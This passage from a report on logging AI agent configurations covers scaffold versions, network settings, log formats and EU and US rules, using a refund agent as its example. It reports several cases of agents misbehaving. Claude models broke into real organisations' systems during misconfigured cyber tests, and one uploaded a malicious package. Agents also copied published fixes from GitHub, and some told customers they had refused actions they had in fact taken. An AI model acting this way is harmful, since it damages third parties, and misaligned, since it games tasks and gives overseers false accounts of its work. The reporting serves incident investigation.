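Opus 4.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent, at about half the cost. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code, but it was run only once in each scaffold, so the gap could be chance. The scores in the two Sonnet rows may differ for reasons other than the scaffold, because the CORE-Agent runs used a high reasoning setting and the leaderboard gives no setting for the Claude Code runs. The team also corrected some grading errors, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%, but it lists no corrected score for CORE-Agent. The scores to compare are therefore the uncorrected ones, 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code.

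The team could not explain the jump. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that the 4.5 models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

Most scaffold changes matter less than this one. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software-repair tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, also found that the ranking of scaffolds depended on the model and the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three models in three scaffolds, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether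 a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

Scaffolds can affect individual models much more than these averages suggest. On a larger set of tasks, Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The gap was associated with responses that hit the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of those scaffolds. Someone choosing a scaffold for many models can rely on the average, but an investigator has one model in one scaffold and can't assume that the pairing is typical.

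Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold between scaffolds, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) is the study closest to the refund agent. It tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank with rules on refunds, withdrawals and transfers. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, but 82.1% when the agent had to search for the bank's policy instead of having it in the prompt. Another model's accuracy varied by less than 2 percentage points across the five scaffolds. The evidence that scaffold effects differ between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

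Rules that needed date arithmetic failed in every scaffold. The reviewer cut overall violations from 9.6% to 6.4%, but it did not reduce violations of the 14-day withdrawal rule, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way. Ordinary code can count days reliably, so the refund agent's log should record whether the scaffold had a date check written in code and whether that check was on.

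In an exploratory analysis, Huyut also found that in 26% of violations the agent sent the customer a message denying the action it had just taken. Anyone reading only those conversations would have recorded a correct refusal, so the log has to include the tool calls that the scaffold executed.

### Computing resources

The machine an agent works on can also affect its results. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six allocations of computing resources. According to *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores under the most and least generous allocations differed by 6 percentage points (p < 0.01), a difference that can exceed the gap between top models on a leaderboard.

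ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that providing up to about three times the specified resources mostly prevented spurious failures. Resources beyond that level let agents solve problems they could not solve before. Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for setting time, processor and memory limits, and its maintainers now require new runs whenever those limits change.

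Small differences in installed software can matter too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds gave agents one copy of Node, which runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, and the grader then crashed.

The refund agent runs no programs of its own, so memory hardly matters. A time limit could matter, because if `find_order` timed out, the model might decide on the refund without a delivery date.

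### What pins a scaffold

Some leaderboards now name the scaffold alongside the model. Snorkel AI, for example, lists Opus 5.5 with Claude Code 2.1.280 at medium effort. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards also require a hash of the environment. A full identification of a scaffold has seven parts.

| Part | What it fixes | Does a version number cover it? |
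|---|---|---|
| Source commit and uncommitted changes | The exact code, including edits that nobody had saved to the repository | Yes, if the developer built the release from saved code |
| Dependency lock file | The exact version of each library | Usually |
| Container image digest | A hash of the packaged system files and programs | Only if the release specifies the image |
| Feature flags | Which optional parts of the code were on | No |
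| Settings fetched from a server | Values the scaffold downloads as it runs | No |
| Context-trimming rules | What the scaffold drops or shortens as a conversation grows | In part |
| Sandbox and network settings | Which files, programs and addresses the agent could reach | No |

A container image often has a readable tag such as `latest`, which, like a model alias, can be reassigned. The digest permanently identifies one image, but it doesn't cover any software the scaffold downloads after it starts. Liu and Han found that OpenCode's search tools download a program the first time an agent uses them.

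A version number identifies the code that a developer released, but the last four parts can all change without a new release. A feature flag lets a company turn on a piece of code for some users, so two people with the same version may be running different scaffolds. Settings on a server, such as the shop's refund limit, can change at any moment.

A scaffold's rules for trimming context are partly in its code, but how it applies them may depend on a setting or the model's input limit. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold. The control sent the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the same model on 169 tasks, the control produced 43 complete solutions and the other configuration produced 72. Lewis limited the model's input to about 20,000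 tokens, far less than most current models accept, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. A log with only the scaffold's name and version would be identical for both configurations.

Sandbox and network settings are configured on the machine, so two companies can run the same release with different access. When Liu and Han first gave agents web access, the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut the connection. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, restricted internet access and hid each project's later history from the agent. On one benchmark, scores in this setup and the standard one differed by 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting and by less than one point for Opus 4.6.

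The version number is still worth logging. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier (2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without matching gains in quality. Ben Sghaier notes that developers often report that an agent got worse after a scaffold update, but they blame the model.

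### Three faults in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code did the same in spring 2026. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints to three changes in the scaffold. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, but they also affected the Claude Agent SDK, which other developers use to build agents.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Log field that would have exposed it |
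|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Effort applied to each request |
| Repeated clearing of past reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Context-trimming setting; tokens read from cache |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | System prompt text or hash |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Claude Code sends the effort level to the API with each request. If a user had never chosen a level, a log of their requests would have changed from "high" to "medium" around 4 March, but a log of their settings would have stayed blank.

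The second change affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its edits. After a long break, the conversation is no longer in the API's cache, and processing it all again is expensive. Anthropic therefore meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept only its latest block of reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive.

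Claude Code cleared old reasoning with an API setting, `clear_thinking_20251015` with `keep:1`. It should have sent the setting only once after a break in the session, but a request log would have shown it on every later turn. A log of the conversation alone could have misled an investigator, because it might still have included reasoning that the API had removed before the model read it. The count of tokens read from the cache was another clue, because each clearing forced the API to process text again. Anthropic believes this reprocessing is why some users reached their usage limits early.

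Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. One was an internal server-side test of message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public build. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. If each session's log had listed its active experiments, engineers could have compared the experiments in the affected sessions with those in their own. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* having 11 open at the time, and estimates spending more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

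Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. It told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effect and found that the limit had lowered performance on one evaluation by about 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

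A user could hardly have detected a drop of that size from results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single runs of an unchanged agent on a coding benchmark can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A logged hash of the system prompt would have shown the change on 16 April from the first request. The stored prompt text could also settle a later dispute. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one Reddit user found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

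Two of the faults were active at once between 26 March and 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. The combined effect at first looked to Anthropic like ordinary variation in feedback. InfoQ describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing first. The files were enough to establish this change, but matching it to one of three overlapping causes required the fields in the table.

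Anthropic now plans to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. This limits the damage from a bad change, but during each rollout, people using the same version will have different scaffolds, so the log should also record which rollout group each session was in.

### Cybersecurity tests that were online by mistake

In July 2026 the missing evidence concerned the network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.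 Anthropic later found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs across the four incidents.

An investigator who had only the prompt would assume that every target was fictional and that the runs had done no harm. One who had only the network settings would see a model with open internet access attacking real companies, but would not know that Anthropic had told it the opposite. Together, the records show that the models were working from a false description of their situation.

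They do not settle how much of the fault lay with the models. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later changed its view, mainly because of Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the stored transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This experiment requires the full transcript and continued access to the model.

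A record of each run's network access would also have made the incidents easier to find. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 runs with the help of an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that had also been online. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that had them. With a reliable network field, a single query could have picked out the runs that were online.

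A log field that recorded only the intended network setting would have been wrong, because both companies mistakenly believed the machines were offline. The log should record both the intended setting and the result of a test, such as an attempt to reach an outside address at the start of the run. Anthropic lists a careful check of all internet paths before the tests among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

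### Versioned agent configurations

Some providers store part of the scaffold record for the developer. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the agent's loop on its own servers and saves the agent's configuration as numbered versions. Anthropic's *Define your agent* lists what a version contains, including the model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills. Version numbers start at 1 and rise whenever an update changes something, and the developer can retrieve the full history. *Managed Agents*, a guide to the service, explains that a version cannot change once created and that each session stays on the version it started with.

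If the refund agent ran on such a service, its log could identify the prompt and tools with an agent ID and a version number. Several things could still change under the same number:

- The environment is a separate object, so the container and network settings need their own entry.
- Anthropic updates its own scaffold. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents it as a benefit that "the harness evolves alongside the model", but version 7 of an agent may run in a different scaffold in December than it did in October.
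- A skill whose version the developer leaves blank defaults to the latest one, according to Anthropic's API reference.
- The configuration lists the MCP servers, whose operators can change their tools.

Delegation can cause the opposite problem. A coordinating agent, which hands work to other agents, keeps using the versions of those agents that were current when the developer last updated the coordinator. If the software company released version 8 of the refund agent, the coordinator could go on using version 7 until someone updated the coordinator too. The log should therefore record the version that ran.

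Microsoft's Foundry platform also saves a new, unchangeable version each time a developer creates or updates a voice agent. Developers can register agents that run on other companies' systems, but Foundry stores only a description of those agents, so a version number would presumably identify the description and not the code.

### Scaffold fields for the refund agent

The software company runs its own scaffold, so it has to record every part itself:

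```
scaffold_version   4.12.0
source_commit      8c41d7e, no uncommitted changes
lock_file          sha256:51be...09aa (text stored)
image_digest       sha256:d3f0...7e12
feature_flags      shop_settings=on, date_check=off
remote_settings    fetch failed 09:12:40Z, blank used
context_rule       condense above 20,000 tokens (not reached)
limits             60 s per tool call, 15 turns
network_intended   provider API, order server
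network_test       settings server unreachable
```

Version 4.12.0 went live on 12 October, and the agent handled refunds normally that day and the next. Suppose an engineer tightened the network rules on the evening of 13 October and left the settings server off the list of permitted addresses. From then on the scaffold could not fetch any shop's refund limit, and it had no code to stop the run when that happened. The `feature_flags` line also records that the scaffold had a delivery-date check, but the company had not turned it on for this shop.

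The company can test both findings more easily than it can test the model. It can check the network rule by starting the same image under the old and new rules and comparing the prompts the scaffold assembles. One run of each should be enough, since no sampling is involved. It can check the delivery-date code by replaying the coat conversation with the flag on. Neither test calls the model, so both would still work after the provider retired the snapshot.

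## Which configuration fields do existing log formats capture?

The software company designed the refund agent's log fields itself. Many developers adopt an existing format instead, which saves work and lets other people's tools read the log. If the format has no field for part of the configuration, the log will lack that part unless the developer adds one.

Three formats cover the main uses. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, sets standard names for the data that running programs report, and its generative AI conventions cover calls to models. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, logs every test. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) records an agent's steps in a standard file that researchers can use to debug agents or train models.

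The table shows how each format treats the fields from the earlier sections. OpenTelemetry's column gives the requirement levels from April 2026. Inspect has no requirement levels because a single program writes its logs, so its column shows what that program saves.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | Inspect | ATIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested model | Required if available | Saved | Optional; one name, not marked as requested or returned |
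| Returned model | Recommended | Saved in raw responses | No separate field |
| Settings | Recommended; no field for effort | Saved | No field for temperature |
| System prompt | Optional, off by default | Saved | Optional |
| Tool definitions | Optional, off by default | Saved in raw requests | Optional |
| Scaffold version | Agent version, required if available | Names the code that ran | Agent version, required |
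| Environment | Absent | Sandbox settings saved | Absent |

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry records each operation, such as a call to a model, as a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines separate fields for the exact names of the model that the scaffold requested and the model that generated the response. A log that follows these conventions would show the alias moving to a new snapshot on 7 October.

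Another field records the provider, but its value can be wrong. Many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the monitoring code may record `openai` for a model that another company runs. The server address, which OpenTelemetry also recommends recording, can help identify the real host.

The settings fields record only what the request contained, so they miss any default that applied. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for temperature, top-p, top-k, seed and output limit, but not for reasoning effort. It does list a reasoning token count, and if the October snapshot had a lower default effort, a drop in that count might be the only sign of it in the log.

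For the scaffold, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes a field for the agent's version, to be recorded when available. The field is a single label and has the same limitations as any other version number.

With the optional fields off, the refund would leave roughly this record:

```
invoke_agent refund-assistant
  gen_ai.agent.version            4.12.0
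chat model-a
  gen_ai.request.model            model-a
  gen_ai.response.model           model-a-2026-10-02
  gen_ai.request.temperature      0.7
  gen_ai.request.max_tokens       2048
  gen_ai.response.id              resp_7f31
  gen_ai.response.finish_reasons  tool_call
  gen_ai.usage.input_tokens       3127
execute_tool issue_refund
  gen_ai.tool.description         Refund an order
```

Unlike the shop's original entry, this record identifies the snapshot. But it omits the order number and the $189, because OpenTelemetry makes a tool call's arguments optional too. An investigator would see that the snapshot had changed a week earlier and might well stop investigating, since the record doesn't show that `refund_days` was blank.

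### Why the prompt is off by default

OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, messages and model outputs by default because they are often sensitive and large. Recording them can raise storage costs and conflict with regulations, and a company may want its engineers to see performance data without reading customers' messages. An older version of the conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, adds that sending so much data could slow the application.

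These reasons are much stronger for the conversation than for the configuration. OpenTelemetry warns that input messages are likely to contain personal data, but it says only that system instructions may contain sensitive information, and it objects to recording tool definitions because of their size. The refund agent's prompt template and tool definitions contain no customer data and take up little space if the software company stores each version once. The default makes sense for messages, but I think it is a poor one for prompt templates and tool definitions.

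Developers who want the contents can put them on the span, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before launch. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the contents separately and putting a reference on the span. This resembles the refund agent's shared prompt store. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not settled on a common format for the reference, so one company's tools might not be able to follow another's references.

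Monitoring systems also often discard a share of their spans to save space. OpenTelemetry advises running the code that uploads contents even for spans that the system will discard. The software company could then have the text of the coat conversation but no span recording which model answered. It would be safer to keep every span from a run that pays out money.

Some products have a single setting that controls logging of both configuration and conversation content. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes one in VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, that turns on logging of system prompts and tool schemas together with users' messages and tool results. A company that wants only the system prompts and schemas would have to filter out the rest.

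### Field names that are still changing

The fields for prompts and tools are fairly new. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for monitoring data, reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions added the system instructions field in version 1.37 and the tool definitions field in version 1.38. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository so that they could develop at their own pace. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August.

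The April text discouraged recording tool definitions by default. The newer text discourages recording only the properties that the format does not require, so whether a default log contains a tool's description depends on whether the format requires one.

Monitoring software built for version 1.36 or earlier of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions is supposed to keep using its old field names unless the developer opts in to the new ones. Two organizations could therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but record the provider under different names, the older `gen_ai.system` and the newer `gen_ai.provider.name`. Anyone pooling their incident reports would need to know which version each organization used.

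### Inspect

According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each Inspect log contains the model, the text generation settings, and a list of solvers, which are the components that work on a task. It also contains the input, message history and events for every test case. The system prompt is one of those messages, so an investigator can normally read it without extra logging.

Inspect saves the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus every call that fails. This is enough to check that the scaffold sends what the developer intended, without storing every call. If the scaffold changed something later in a run, the raw request for that call would be missing unless the developer had turned on full logging. For most major providers, Inspect also records an identifier for every request, including retries, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular call.

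UK AISI reports that logs from typical agent tests shrank about tenfold after Inspect began storing repeated messages once and using better compression. The reduction is larger for longer tasks.

An Inspect log holds enough configuration for Inspect to resume an interrupted test and finish the remaining cases. It names the task file, the solver, the model endpoint and the sandbox settings. But the log only names the code, so the resumed part may run differently if someone has since edited the task file. UK AISI tells users to retry only logs they trust, because the log determines which code runs, and a forged one could make an investigator's machine run an attacker's program.

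### ATIF and local session files

*Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, from the documentation for Harbor, a framework that runs agents on test tasks, describes files that contain every message, tool call and tool result but much less configuration detail. In the Go project's code for the format, the agent's name and version are always present, while the model name and tool definitions are optional. A developer could put the temperature in a free-form field called `extra`, but other people's tools would not read it from there.

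The file can contain one model name for the whole run and another for each step. The step names could reveal a change of model partway through the run if the software writing the file records the name the provider returned, not the name the software requested.

ATIF can record the system prompt but does not require it. According to Rust library documentation on Docs.rs, a step can come from the user, the agent or the "system". Harbor's complete example of a valid file has a user question, two agent steps and no system prompt.

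Version 1.4 of ATIF added an optional field for the token IDs of the prompt, the exact sequence the model read. For an open-weight model, these could show the tool definitions and any text the chat template added, as well as the system prompt. But only developers who run the model themselves, or whose host returns the tokens, can fill in the field. ATIF is still developing, and a Python package on PyPI already implements version 1.8.

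Claude Code and Codex also write session files on the user's machine. Neither tool's files can contain the model's full input, because the provider adds text after the request leaves the machine. A user can check whether a session file contains the prompt text that the tool sends by searching for a sentence known to be in that text. For Claude Code sessions from 16 to 20 April 2026, one such sentence is the instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words.

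Harbor can produce ATIF files for both tools. Converting a log to ATIF standardizes its format but cannot restore a system prompt missing from the original log.

### Internet-Drafts

Some proposals for agent records are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They expire after six months unless their authors replace them. An individual's draft, such as `draft-sharif-agent-audit-trail`, a proposal for audit logs of agents' actions, has no standing as an IETF standard.

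*Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026), a draft that expires on 27 December 2026, has fields for an agent's system instructions, tools, memory settings, and preferred and fallback model providers. It covers more of the configuration than ATIF does, but it describes how a developer defined an agent, not what happened in a run. An AAIF file for the refund agent could contain the correct refund rule even if the model received a rule with no number in it.

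### Contents in research, labels in production

Formats that researchers use to repeat runs tend to keep the configuration text itself, as Hagar's TRACE and Inspect do. Formats for monitoring live products tend to keep names and numbers instead. OpenTelemetry does this by default, and so does Vispute and Kadam's format for outage investigations.

Researchers use ATIF, which keeps the whole conversation but treats most of the configuration as optional, probably because someone training a model on the file needs the agent's steps more than its temperature setting. OpenTelemetry identifies the model better than ATIF does, perhaps because companies that pay for each token want to know which model they used.

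Inspect drops most raw requests to save space, while OpenTelemetry recommends that some production systems keep the contents in separate storage. A company that follows this recommendation could have a fuller record than a researcher who uses Inspect's defaults.

A product may also record less in the same format. NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* documents an exporter in NeMo Flow, NVIDIA's software for running agents. The exporter is off by default. It omits the tool definitions and lists the model as "unknown" if the individual calls don't name one. Unless the developer sets an agent version, it records the version of NeMo Flow instead. If the refund agent ran on NeMo Flow and the software company did not set its own version number for the agent, the files from before and after the 12 October release could all show the same version.

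## What do laws and regulators require?

Few log formats hold the whole configuration by default, so whether a developer records it may depend on the law. The refund agent falls outside the main AI laws. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they apply only to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety parts of regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. If the software company also sold an agent that screens job applicants, the Act would cover it, and a rejected applicant might want to know which model and prompt produced the decision.

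The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The provider of the hiring agent is the software company, not the company that runs the model, so the software company has the provider's duties.

### Article 12 and the missing version field

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to spotting situations that could make the system a risk or amount to a "substantial modification" of it, helping the developer monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

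Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a crowd, have a minimum list of log contents. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly applies this list to every high-risk system.

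Article 12 does not mention a model version, a prompt or a sampling setting, even for biometric systems. The best argument that logs need them rests on the first purpose, which includes identifying substantial modifications. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the developer did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new model or a rewritten prompt could be such a change, and a log that records neither would be of little help in detecting it.

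The argument doesn't show that developers must record the model version with each decision, as an investigator would want. A developer could log a model change once, on the day it happened. You could then usually tell from the dates which version made a decision, but not during a gradual rollout. A developer can also plan for a change in advance, so that it doesn't meet the definition of a substantial modification. And Article 12 requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which people could interpret differently.

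Engineers who apply Article 12 of the EU AI Act already infer fields that it does not list. For example, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* derives dataset identifiers and run IDs from it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log with inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight.

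### Versions in the technical documentation

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires developers to write technical documentation before selling a system and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, any pre-trained systems from other companies and how the developer used or modified them, and relevant changes over the system's life. The annex does not name system prompts, though its entries on design specifications and key design choices could cover them.

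A developer therefore has to keep both documentation of what each version consists of and a log of what happened on a given day. The wording does not expressly require a log entry to include the version number that would connect it to the documentation. The software company could have excellent documentation for versions 4.11 and 4.12 of its hiring agent and still be unable to tell which one rejected a particular applicant.

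The developer also needs information from the company that runs the model. Article 25, in the amended text on EUR-Lex, requires the developer and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. Suppliers that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The developer could use this agreement to get the exact snapshot name with every response and advance notice before an alias switches to a different snapshot. The Act doesn't list either item, so a small developer would have to negotiate for them.

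Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a developer investigating a serious incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. A developer whose agent calls a model through an alias can't fully guarantee that the system stays unchanged, since the alias could start pointing to a different model version in the meantime.

### Dates after the 2026 changes

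The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. The logging and documentation duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that relies on the exemption would want a dated record of its changes.

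The amendments did not change the wording of Article 12 or the retention rules, but they loosened related duties. Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger companies, may give the Annex IV information in a simplified form that the Commission will write. For AI in regulated products, the Commission can limit several of the Act's requirements, including those on logs, in cases where product law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

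### The draft logging standards

A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard has been published so far, on quality management, and the lateness of the standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

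Two logging standards are in preparation: the international ISO/IEC 24970, which describes logging in general, and the European prEN 18229-1, which builds on it and connects it to Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a planned 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970, and the European catalogue listing gives June 2027 as the forecast date for the European edition.

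The public part of CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on in the winter of 2025–26, describes log entries that can contain a time, an identifier for the component or person that generated the entry, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. Developers choose which events to log according to risk. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes, the failed operation, retries, fallback mechanisms, times and component identifiers among the items in the draft's clause on required information.

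Two of these items come close to a configuration record. The component identifier could give the exact model snapshot, but it could also be just `model-a`. The fallback entry could record a switch to a weaker model after a safety check, at least where the developer treats the switch as an error. Neither item would record the prompt, and VDE's summary has no entry for a model version or sampling settings.

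The draft's introduction also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. That weakens the case for using risk to choose which configuration fields to log. Nobody at the software company would have rated `refund_days` as a risk before the settings server became unreachable, and recording it would have taken a few bytes.

CEN's draft standard *prEN 18229-1* has the strongest wording on versions. It defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from the logs to verify that it matched "the version placed on the market". An authority could hardly verify this from a log that doesn't record the version. If the final standard keeps this definition and the EU cites the standard, developers who follow it will have good reason to log a version identifier. They could still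 choose whether that identifier covers the prompt and the model or only the scaffold's release number.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI logs, and procurement memorandum M-26-04 covers only models that federal agencies buy. The most specific official wording comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025).

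According to FINRA's chapter *GenAI*, monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting", and tracking which model version the firm used and when. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that this advice is much more specific than the previous year's. The summary omits the words "may include", but FINRA introduces the whole list as things that firms "may want to consider" and describes the report as a resource for firms.

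These suggestions concern generative AI in general. In a separate passage on agents, FINRA warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, but doesn't mention model versions or prompts there. The term "prompt logs" is also ambiguous. A firm could store every question its staff typed but no system prompt, and reasonably believe that it had followed the advice.

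A brokerage firm has binding duties that could cover some of this material. FINRA points out that its rules on supervision and recordkeeping apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. If an AI agent writes to a customer, federal securities rules generally require the firm to keep the message for three years, but they do not specifically require it to keep the prompt that led to the message.

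State laws on frontier AI require incident reports, but these can be very short. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models and to severe events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer normally has 15 days to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours that gives the date, the reasons and a plain description.

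Neither law requires the report to list the model version, prompt or scaffold as a separate item, though a developer could mention them in the description and a regulator could ask for more. Short reports make sense when the deadline is three days, because the developer may not yet know the cause. But the developer knows the exact version on the first day, so even a short report could include it, as Ezell and colleagues recommend.

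The EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models come closer to requiring these records. Developers of these models must report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the accompanying code of practice called for reports to include the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. The final code, from July 2025, also asks signatories to identify the model involved and the inputs that contributed to its output. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still report serious incidents.

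### Cars and trading algorithms

Regulators of other automated systems already require event records to identify the software involved. For example, UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to cars that can keep to a motorway lane without the driver's attention, requires a recorder in the car that stores an entry whenever the lane-keeping system turns on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where appropriate, a reason.

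The software present at the time of each entry must be clearly identifiable, either from its version numbers or from a single identification number. Amendments in force since 2023, which raised the system's top speed from 60 to 130 km/h, kept this requirement.

A single number works for a car because the manufacturer controls the software and an authority has approved what the number stands for. An agent's developer often controls neither the model nor the outside tools, and no authority approves each new prompt. A car-style record would also not have shown that the refund agent's settings were missing, even though it would have identified the software correctly. The scaffold was version 4.12.0 both on 13 October, when refunds were normal, and on 14 October, when the settings failed to load.

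EU rules on algorithmic trading deal with changes more directly. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to record every material change to its trading software, so that it can determine when the change happened, who made it, who approved it and what it was. Applied to the refund agent, the rule would have produced an entry like this:

```
changed_at    2026-10-12T15:20:00Z
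changed_by    engineer 17
approved_by   release manager
change        30-day limit moved from prompt text to shop settings
```

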